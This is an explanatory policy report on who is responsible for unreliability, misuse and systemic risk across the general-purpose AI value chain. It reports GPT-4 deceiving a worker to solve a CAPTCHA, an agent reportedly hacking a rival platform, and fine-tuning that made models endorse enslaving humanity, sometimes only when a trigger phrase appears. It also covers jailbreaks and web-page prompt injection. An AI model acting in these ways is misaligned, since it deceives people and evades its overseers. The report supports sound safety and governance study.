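# Governing General-Purpose AI: Who Is Responsible for Unreliability, Misuse and Systemic Risks across the Value Chain

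## What is general-purpose AI, and which actors and risks are involved?

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task. The same model can summarise a contract, write computer code and answer a medical question, although nobody designed it specifically for any of those jobs. A few companies train such models. Thousands of other organisations supply those companies, build products on the models or use those products, and the people affected by the products usually know nothing about the companies earlier in the value chain. Governing general-purpose AI largely means deciding which of these parties must prevent each harm and who is responsible if it occurs.

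### Models and systems

Older AI was mostly task-specific. A bank that wanted to predict which borrowers would default trained a model on past loans and their outcomes, and the model could only make that prediction. Its developers knew what it would be used for and often worked with the customer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift away from this kind of AI to self-supervision, a training method in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For a language model, developers hide words in a large body of text and train the model to predict them. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which can then be used for tasks it wasn't trained on.

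Developing a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. This cost is the main reason so many companies build on someone else's model.

The most important legal definition is in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which defines a model as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products, regardless of how its maker sells or releases it. The definition includes models trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data but doesn't require such training, so the test is what the model can do. The boundaries are still vague. Bengio and colleagues include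 programs that predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, since researchers can adapt them to many tasks in biology, but someone thinking of chatbots might well leave them out.

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) plus the code that turns an input into an output. People usually use models through an AI system, a finished product that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and safeguards. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other software. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are often part of the system too. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in safety, while a fault in the model can appear in both.

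### A chain from model to law firm

Harvey is an AI assistant for lawyers. In February 2023, the international law firm Allen & Overy said it was giving Harvey to more than 3,500 of its lawyers in 43 offices. Its announcement, *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023), described Harvey as built on a version of OpenAI's latest models "enhanced for legal work". Harvey later moved its platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, partly because law firms already trusted Azure and partly because European customers required models on European servers.

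In this chain, OpenAI is the model developer, Microsoft the host, Harvey the integrator, the law firm the deployer and the lawyer the user. The client whose contract the lawyer is drafting doesn't use the software but is affected by the result.

Real value chains become more complicated than this. In 2023 the law firm, now called A&O Shearman, launched its own contract tool, ContractMatrix. According to Harvey's customer story *A&O Shearman*, the tool combines Harvey's technology with OpenAI models that the firm reaches through Microsoft, and it bases answers on the firm's own contract templates to make fabricated content less likely. For this tool, the law firm is an integrator as well as a deployer. Harvey has also started using models from more developers. In May 2025, its *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025) explained that it was adding Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud and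 Google's Gemini models through Google's, because its engineers had found that they performed better in certain contexts. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* also includes Anthropic itself, but notes that customers who keep their data outside the United States may get Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google, so the route to the same model can depend on where a customer's data is kept.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, found the same tangle on a much larger scale. They started from 36 model providers, used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 organisations. Many of these hold several roles at once, and some links are circular, as when user data go back upstream to improve the model. They conclude that the structure is a network rather than a line. Their map is densest around the big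 developers, and they had no access to private deals, so the real network is presumably messier. "Value chain" is still a useful name for it, as long as "upstream" means only nearer to the making of a model and "downstream" only nearer to its final use.

### What each actor controls and can see

The suppliers of computing power are furthest upstream. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of them. These companies control whether a large training run can happen and on what terms. They can see how much capacity a customer uses, but can tell little from this about what the model is learning or how people will use it.

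Data suppliers include social media platforms and firms such as Scale AI, which source and label training data. Suppliers decide what the data includes and omits, though a labelling firm may never learn which product its labels influence. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties in AI supply chains, data suppliers have a significant indirect influence on outcomes far downstream, even if they have nothing to do with the models.

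The model developer makes the most decisions, including which data to use, how to train the model, what to test, which safeguards to add, whom to sell to and at what price. It knows more than anyone about the model's limits and failures, but much less about how the model will be used. Wang and colleagues argue that many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or even impossible for its developer to foresee, whereas the developer of a loan-default model knew exactly what the bank wanted.

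A modifier changes a model that someone else trained, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, for example. Wang and colleagues point out that the modifier can do this without knowing how the original model was built, and that the original developer may not know about the fine-tuning. The altered model may then behave in ways that neither has tested.

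The host runs the model on its servers, receives requests and sends back answers. It can refuse a customer, limit the volume of use, switch the service off and keep records of the traffic. The host is often also the model's developer, or the cloud company that supplied the computing power for training. The host cannot tell from the traffic how an answer is used, such as whether a lawyer checks it before pasting it into a contract.

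The integrator turns the model into a product with a purpose. It writes the standing instructions, picks the documents and tools that the model may use, and adds filters. It can watch how the product behaves in its own trade, but with a hosted model it cannot look inside. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that the companies in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, yet they are the ones who adapt the model for the settings in which harm occurs. (Reed and colleagues call these companies "deployers". In the AI Act, and here, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work.)

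The deployer knows the setting best and decides whether to use the product, for which decisions, and how closely its staff must check the output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the AI Act, attributes technical expertise and resources mostly to the model's provider, and knowledge of the context to the integrator and the deployer, so that each depends on the others for measures it cannot take alone.

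Users write requests and decide whether to believe the answers. Some are employees of a deployer, and others are private individuals with an account. Because they see one answer at a time, they have difficulty judging how often answers are wrong.

The affected person, such as a job applicant whom a system ranks low or the law firm's client, has no part in producing the output, controls nothing in the chain, and may not know that a model was involved.

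Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works, and that placing every obligation on one party would make it liable for things it doesn't know about or control. They add that some risks arise only when technologies from different companies interact. In such cases, there may be no one upstream who knew of the risk and did not disclose it.

### Hosted access and open weights

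How a model is released strongly affects what its developer can see and do afterwards. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the integrator's software sends requests and receives answers through a programming interface (API). With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

*The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) compares what developers and downstream companies can do under hosted access and open release. A developer that offers hosted access sets the conditions of entry. It can log requests, look for patterns of misuse and respond to them, and it can keep improving the model from what it learns about its use. The downstream company gets computing power as part of the service and need not understand the model's technical details, but it is limited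 in how far it can test or retrain the model. Some developers send back only the output, while others permit extensive fine-tuning through the API. With an open release, contact between the two can end after one download. The downstream company can then inspect the parameters directly and change them, provided it has the computing power, and the developer no longer controls what happens with the model.

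This loss of control is permanent. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall open weights, and that people can run the models unmonitored and remove their safeguards more easily. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a hosted model can replace the model for every customer. If the weights are public, it can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch.

Open weights also have advantages for responsibility. Outside researchers can study the model without asking permission, and a law firm that runs one on its own machines keeps its clients' papers away from every company upstream. However, no one upstream would notice if somebody at the firm abused the model. Hosted access has the opposite problem because, as Küspert and colleagues put it, it centralises control in the hands of the actors who are already the most powerful.

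The two routes also overlap. Cloud companies host open-weight models too, and they can withdraw their own service but not the copies that others hold. Even a developer that never releases its weights may be unable to keep its model's abilities to itself, because others can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

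### The 2023 risk map

The division of risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risk comes from *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief of 20 July 2023 for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, since renamed interface. The brief lists nine risks, three in each class, and the examples in the table are taken from it.

| Class | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
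| Unreliability | Discrimination and stereotypes | Women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors from the image generator Stable Diffusion; 39% of US doctors are women |
| Unreliability | Misinformation and privacy violations | A New York lawyer used false legal research from ChatGPT; models have reproduced phone numbers and medical documents from their training data |
| Unreliability | Accidents | A factory robot fails to recognise a worker and injures them (hypothetical) |
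| Misuse | Cybercrime | Personalised phishing messages lead victims to a convincing fake bank website |
| Misuse | Biosecurity threats | A layperson gets help with producing a biological weapon |
| Misuse | Politically motivated misuse | Cheap disinformation for each individual reader; automated surveillance of what people write and say |
| Systemic risk | Economic concentration and inequality | A few developers decide who gets access to the technology and take much of the income |
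| Systemic risk | Ideological uniformity | The values that developers build into a model do not fit diverse and changing social views |
| Systemic risk | Disruption from adoption faster than society can adapt | Upheaval in jobs, schools and public debate, and harm to mental health |

The classes differ by cause. With unreliability, nobody wants the harm. Maham and Küspert trace it to models whose inner workings even their developers do not understand, and to a range of possible inputs too large for anyone to test in full. With misuse, a person does want the harm, and the model may be working perfectly well. Systemic risk in their sense comes from the concentration of development in a few companies and from the speed with which everyone else adopts the results. (The AI Act uses the same phrase for something narrower, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.)

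In the law firm example, the risk is unreliability if the assistant invents a court ruling and a lawyer relies on it. It is misuse if someone at the firm has the assistant draft convincing papers for a fraud. Even if the assistant makes no errors and nobody abuses it, there is a systemic risk if every large firm comes to depend on the same two or three developers, who then raise their prices. Better testing would help with the invented ruling, but it would do little against the fraud and nothing about the prices. Maham and Küspert likewise argue that misuse and systemic risks would remain even if a model were entirely trustworthy and reliable.

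They also warn that the classes overlap. An unreliable model whose makers have not checked whether its output is true is easier to misuse for spreading disinformation. Bias in training data can deepen social injustice and so worsen the concentration of economic power. They could have added an overlap they mention only in a footnote. When a user "jailbreaks" a model by wording a request to get round its safeguards, the user means harm, but the attempt succeeds because a safeguard was unreliable.

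Maham and Küspert's "accidents" category, one of nine, covers both the factory robot and the possibility that an advanced model might seek power or deceive people in pursuit of a goal. In 2023 their evidence for such power-seeking or deception came mostly from early experiments, such as a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that an online worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. By July 2026 Reed and colleagues could cite a report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent, a model set up to act on its own with software tools, had hacked a rival platform by itself. That harm fits the category because no human intended it, but it is doubtful whether "accident" is still a good word for it.

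The evidence on misuse has also changed. Maham and Küspert thought it unclear how much the models would add to cyberattacks. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI. They also found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

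### Other ways of sorting the risks

Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same three classes, which they call malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but they include different risks in them. Malicious use covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They divide malfunctions into ordinary reliability problems and loss of control, which gives the extreme end of the 2023 "accidents" category its own heading. The systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

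That makes eight risks, and some of the nine from 2023 have no counterpart among them. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition included. It also has no heading for economic concentration or ideological uniformity. This narrowing matters for responsibility because a deployer or an integrator can cause discrimination and privacy violations with an ordinary model.

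*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a group centred at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the broadest collection. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The 65 documents covered only eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covered them all. All nine risks in the 2023 map fit into this scheme, but the map has no heading for several of the subdomains, including environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from many AI agents interacting. Just 5% of the documents covered this last subdomain, a small share now that companies have begun to run agents in large teams.

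Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, in more detail than Maham and Küspert. They asked whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm follows from pursuing a goal or comes unexpectedly, and whether it arises before or after deployment. This allows for an AI system that causes harm in pursuit of a goal, which fits poorly under "accidents". Of the risks in the collection, 41% had an AI system as the cause and 39% had humans, with the rest unclear; 62% arose after deployment and 13% before. However, the single category "human" covers a developer that skipped a test, an employer that stopped checking the output and a fraudster.

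### What the map leaves open

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Maham and Küspert wanted it to include direct rules for the developers of general-purpose models. Their main reason was that products inherit structural features of the underlying model, so an integrator cannot fully manage faults that began upstream. This is a good argument for giving developers some duties, but a legislator would still have to decide how to divide the duties for each of the nine risks among all the actors in the chain.

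A hiring tool might rank women below equally qualified men. The bias may come from the developer's training data, a modifier's fine-tuning or the criteria the integrator chose, and the employer may have made it worse by letting the tool reject people without a human check. The map groups all of these under one risk, discrimination. It doesn't show how to divide the blame, how much a modifier has to change the model before becoming responsible for it, what the developer had to tell the others about known weaknesses, or which of them owes the rejected applicant compensation. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate such a system into its original parts once a second company has altered the model, so even a clear rule might be hard to apply.

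It is easy to identify who misused a model but harder to say who should have stopped them. A host can close the user's account, but a developer that has published its model's weights has no such control. The map does not settle whether that developer has less responsibility because it can do less, or should have taken more care before publishing the weights.

Responsibility for systemic risk is even harder to assign. If every large law firm relies on the same few models, neither the firms that chose them nor the developers that sold them have done anything wrong. Maham and Küspert proposed public measures beyond the AI Act, including redistribution, education programmes and international agreements. These would make governments responsible for part of the problem, but Maham and Küspert did not say how much of it a company should be responsible for.

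## How do a model's faults reach the products built on it?

A fault usually enters a model during training. A developer trains a language model to predict text, and a sentence citing a court ruling can be equally plausible whether or not the ruling exists. Later training can teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, follow earlier researchers in blaming tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. A guess scores 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance scores none, so a developer that trains for high scores also trains the model to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the model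 is more likely to be right than wrong.

Other faults go undetected because nobody tests for them. A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of past loans held back from training. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the results are a weak guide to performance in a real job, partly because the tests seldom resemble the job and partly because later instructions and fine-tuning can markedly change the model's behaviour.

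An integrator then builds a product that sends its requests to the model, so the product inherits the fault. Maham and Küspert cited a market survey that listed more than 800 applications built on general-purpose models in July 2023, up from 300 that January, and warned that one model's shortcomings could spread to thousands of products. Finally, a user uses the product in conditions that the developer never tested. For example, a lawyer might ask about a minor court in a small country, which the model learned very little about, and get an invented ruling even though all of the integrator's demonstrations went well.

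Some faults in a product originate after the base model is built. Someone who modifies the model may add a fault, or one may arise only when an otherwise sound model is used for a particular task. A fault's origin largely determines who can find it and who can repair it.

### Faults inherited from the model

The tendency to guess is probably the best-measured inherited fault. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measure it with a test that asks for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. The questions are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model can't use search or other tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. A second model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000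 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct (incorrect, partly correct or not attempted). The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

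Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, puts the rate for OpenAI's newest models at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

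A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. The table compares the rate with the share of wrong answers for four models. The wrong-answer column, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and the share of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because they are calculated from the firm's published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
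|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is almost never wrong, but it fails to give a full answer to about half of the questions. Which model is safer depends on the product. A law firm that looks up every citation might prefer the model with the most correct answers, but a helpline whose callers cannot check anything would do better with one that declines to answer instead of guessing.

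These figures don't measure the error rates of finished products, because the questions are unusually hard and many products let the model search documents, which should prevent some wrong answers. Search won't prevent all of them, since a model that misjudges its own knowledge may also fail to search when it needs to, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

The developer can do the most about this fault because it can retrain the model. But newer models don't always guess less. OpenAI's guessing rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, while the share of correct answers grew by 10 percentage points. An integrator that tested its product on one version can't assume the next will guess as rarely.

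A modifier can fine-tune a model to decline more questions in its own field, and can measure the result there. An integrator with only hosted access cannot change the parameters, but it can choose a model that guesses less, supply trusted documents, and use ordinary software to check that every cited ruling exists in a legal database. It can sometimes also choose the effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so paying for more computation can make this particular fault worse.

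The deployer can detect wrong answers only by comparing them with something it knows to be true. It can require staff to make these checks, and it can report errors upstream and stop using the product for the kinds of question it gets wrong. But a guess reads just like a known fact, and organisations often buy an AI system because they lack the expertise to answer the questions themselves. An error will go unnoticed if nobody in the chain has an independent source for the answer.

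### Faults added by modification

Fine-tuning can damage parts of a model's behaviour that the modifier never meant to change. The best-known evidence is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security hole, with no warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

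The researchers then asked the altered model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was just bored. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment" because a narrow change had produced a wide range of bad behaviour that nobody had trained for.

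Insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same kind of insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. This model did not become hostile. The researchers think the apparent intention behind the code mattered, and that the first model had learned something like malice towards the user as well as a coding habit.

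In another variant, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions mainly when the phrase was present. Someone who tested this model without knowing the phrase would have concluded that it was fine.

Later work suggested that the effect was easier to produce, and easier to reverse, than it had first seemed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, very small by current standards. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in the training text, that could help predict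 whether a model would behave this way. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour.

These experiments show that a company that modifies a model can't assume the model's behavior outside the company's own field has stayed the same, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in business. Betley and colleagues filled the whole training set with insecure code and chose questions likely to reveal the effect, and most of the answers were still normal. A software company that fine-tunes a model on its own old code will accidentally include some security holes, but also a great deal of sound code.

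The modifier is best placed to detect such a change, because it has both the original and the modified model. It can ask both the same broad questions and, if the new one is worse, clean the data, retrain or go back to the original. But it may test only what it wanted to improve. A company that wanted a better coding assistant would test the model's code and have no particular reason to ask it about boredom or the future of humanity.

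The developer's options depend on how the modifier got the model. If the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, the developer can screen the training examples and test the altered model before anyone uses it. If the weights are open, the developer normally doesn't know that the model has been modified. An integrator that buys a fine-tuned model can run the before-and-after comparison only if it knows which model the modifier started from, so it depends on the documentation it receives. It can add filters or change supplier, but without the weights or a fine-tuning service it cannot undo the damage itself. The deployer may notice an odd answer and report it, but might never ask the kind of question that reveals the fault if the product has a narrow purpose.

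Comparing the two versions also partly answers Wang and colleagues' doubt that anyone can separate an altered system into its original parts. If only the altered version gives hostile answers, the fine-tuning triggered them. But the original model's training had left it open to such a change, and the comparison can't show how much that contributed to the fault. (Under the AI Act, some modifications also shift legal duties to the modifier.) When a fault depends on an unknown trigger, the comparison may show nothing, and neither the developer nor anyone downstream has a dependable way to find the fault.

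### Faults that appear only in a particular use

A model can do well on general tests and still fail at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability, but 14 points lower on one of the firm's coding tests, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, because it more often left key facts out of its responses. For a company whose product explains software to programmers, the newer model might well be a worse component. This drop showed up on a public test, but most uses have no such test.

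Sometimes a product causes harm even though the model does its particular job correctly. For example, the integrator of a hiring product might instruct a model to summarise CVs and flag gaps in employment. If the model does this accurately but an employer rejects every flagged applicant, the employer will turn away many women who took time off to raise children. Testing the model alone could not reveal this discrimination, because it results from the combination of an accurate summary, the integrator's instruction and the employer's rule. Wang and colleagues call the mistake of evaluating a technology without the people and institutions around it a "framing trap", and think it is largely unavoidable when testing the general-purpose model itself.

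The integrator can test much closer to the real use. Harvey, for example, has compiled a test of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Artificial Analysis uses a version of it in which three models judge each piece of work, and a document containing a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This test is far more informative for a law firm than a general knowledge test, but it doesn't include the firm's own templates, clients or habits, and it can't show whether an associate will read the document before sending it.

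An integrator that finds a fault of this kind can often repair it quickly by rewriting the instructions, changing the documents that the model consults or removing a function. The hiring company could stop flagging gaps. The deployer can see things that the integrator can't, such as which applicants its managers reject after reading the summaries, and it can change its own rule or put a person in charge of the decision. A modifier can help if the fault arises because the model lacks a specialist skill, but in the hiring example there would be nothing to fine-tune.

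The developer learns of a model's faults mainly from complaints. It can then change the model for everyone, but a change that improves one product may make another worse. For example, if the developer makes the model mention every minor detail to please programmers, people who want short summaries will be worse off.

Some errors go unnoticed by all of these companies. An employer that hires an unsuitable person finds out when they do the job badly, but if it rejects a suitable one, it usually never sees them work. The error therefore doesn't appear in the employer's records, and the integrator gets no complaint. The developer has at most the text of the applicant's CV. Finding such errors would take a deliberate check, such as having experts reassess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing how the system assessed them.

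### When many products share a fault

When many employers rely on the same model, one fault can lead all of them to reject the same applicant. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the power of 10, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on identical decisions by one model, the chance is 1 in 10, because any applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them.

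Qualified applicants receive one wrong rejection on average in both cases. If the errors are independent, almost every qualified applicant gets several chances, and a rejection by one employer does them little harm. When all employers make identical decisions, nine in ten qualified applicants are accepted everywhere and the tenth is rejected by every employer. Each employer has an error rate of 10% either way, so it could not tell the two situations apart even with a perfect audit of its own decisions.

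Real employers would fall in between. They hire for different jobs and give the model different instructions, and the same model can produce different answers to the same request. They may also use different models. If five employers use one model and five use another, and the two models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant falls to 1 in 100. But if the second model wrongly rejects half of the people whom the first wrongly rejects, the chance is 1 in 20. Having a choice of suppliers therefore protects applicants more when different models make different mistakes.

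*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, using answers recorded on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

Models in the study had more errors in common when they shared a developer or a design, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. These models are now old. If the pattern has continued, an employer that replaces one leading model with another will see more of the old one's errors repeated than the change of supplier suggests. An integrator that has a second model check the first one's work will also catch fewer errors than it would if the two models' errors were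 independent.

The 60% figure can't be used directly in the ten-employer calculation. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the calculation depends on the chance that one model is wrong when the other is. In a yes-or-no hiring decision, two models that are both wrong about an applicant always agree. Kim and colleagues' résumé task is closer to the example, although it tests models rather than the complete hiring process of ten companies.

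Developers could reduce the harm by removing the underlying error, but none of them can see which applicants other developers' models reject. An integrator that serves many employers might notice that its product repeatedly rejects the same person, if its contracts let it combine the employers' data. An employer could choose an unusual model or have people read some of the rejected applications, but it would pay for this itself while much of the benefit went to applicants whom other employers had rejected. A modifier could make its version differ from the rest, but this would help only if the version didn't also make more errors. Only the rejected applicant is certain to know about all ten decisions, and they can't easily tell from the rejection letters whether the decisions reflect ten separate judgements or one.

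## At which points in the chain can misuse be prevented?

Misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm. Companies can build a model that lacks the dangerous ability, keep the person away from it, block the harmful request, or stop the result from reaching its victims. Their options depend largely on how the person gets hold of the model. In their 2023 risk map, Maham and Küspert described three routes: using a hosted model whose safeguards are missing or fail, downloading an open-weight model, and using a model that has leaked or that someone has stolen from its developer. (AI agents that broke into outside systems during developers' own tests are a separate problem, because no person intended the harm.)

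Someone with downloaded or stolen weights can run a private copy, which puts most of the measures below out of reach.

| Measure | Who can take it | With a hosted model | With a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Developer | Limits what the model knows | Still limits it, unless someone retrains the model on that material |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Works unless a user gets round it | Fine-tuning can remove it |
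| Screening customers | Developer, host | Keeps some people out | No effect |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Developer, host | Can interrupt misuse | No effect |
| Filtering requests and answers | Developer, host, integrator | Protects each product that has the filter | The person can leave the filter out |
| Taking a model off a download site | Hosting site | Not applicable | Stops new downloads there, but leaves existing copies |
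| Removing harmful output | Platform | Limits its spread | Limits its spread |

### What a developer can build in

Developers can prevent some misuse by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A model cannot simply recite a technique that was absent from its training data, however a user words the request. But developers train on enormous collections of web pages, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) warns that clearing such collections of toxic or inaccurate material is very difficult or sacrifices a lot of data. Dangerous science is presumably no easier to remove. Filtering is also better suited to removing detailed facts about pathogens, which fill a small part of the web, than the skill of finding flaws in programs. Programmers need that same skill to repair software, so a developer could hardly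 remove it without ruining the model as a programming tool.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a request's text may not show whether it is harmful. An email asking a customer to confirm a payment may be routine or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it. Some users also find wordings that get around the refusals. Maham and Küspert add that an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a model is likely to read, so an honest user's assistant may end up following the attacker's instructions.

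Only the developer and any cloud company that stores a model's weights can protect the weights from theft. A related problem is keeping outsiders from using a restricted hosted model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model reserved for selected organisations, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

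### Screening customers and monitoring accounts

The company that hosts a model can check who its customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few before monitoring stopped the campaign. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the extent of the operation, closing accounts and notifying victims.

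The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It found that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods and did not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. That finding predates the much stronger models of 2026. Such reports also cannot show how common misuse is, because a developer can describe only the misuse it detects.

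### Limiting access by type of customer: the Mythos models

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and withheld its Mythos Preview model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool.

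Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. A programme of about 200 organisations leaves out most of those with software to defend, and even its members were finding flaws faster than anyone could verify and repair them.

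On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

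Anthropic's classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions, but that can still affect many honest users. If one session in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse and the classifiers intervene in 5% of sessions, they intervene 500 times for each attempt, and at least 499 of those interventions affect people who meant no harm. A weaker answer is less annoying than none, but biologists had reason to complain because Anthropic sent most requests in their field to a weaker model.

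Early tests of the classifiers were encouraging. In one outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when testers tried 30 publicly known ways of getting round safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them completely. It relies on monitoring to catch what gets through, so it requires all traffic on these models to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic had written only a week before the launch that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release, so outsiders had little time to check what had changed.

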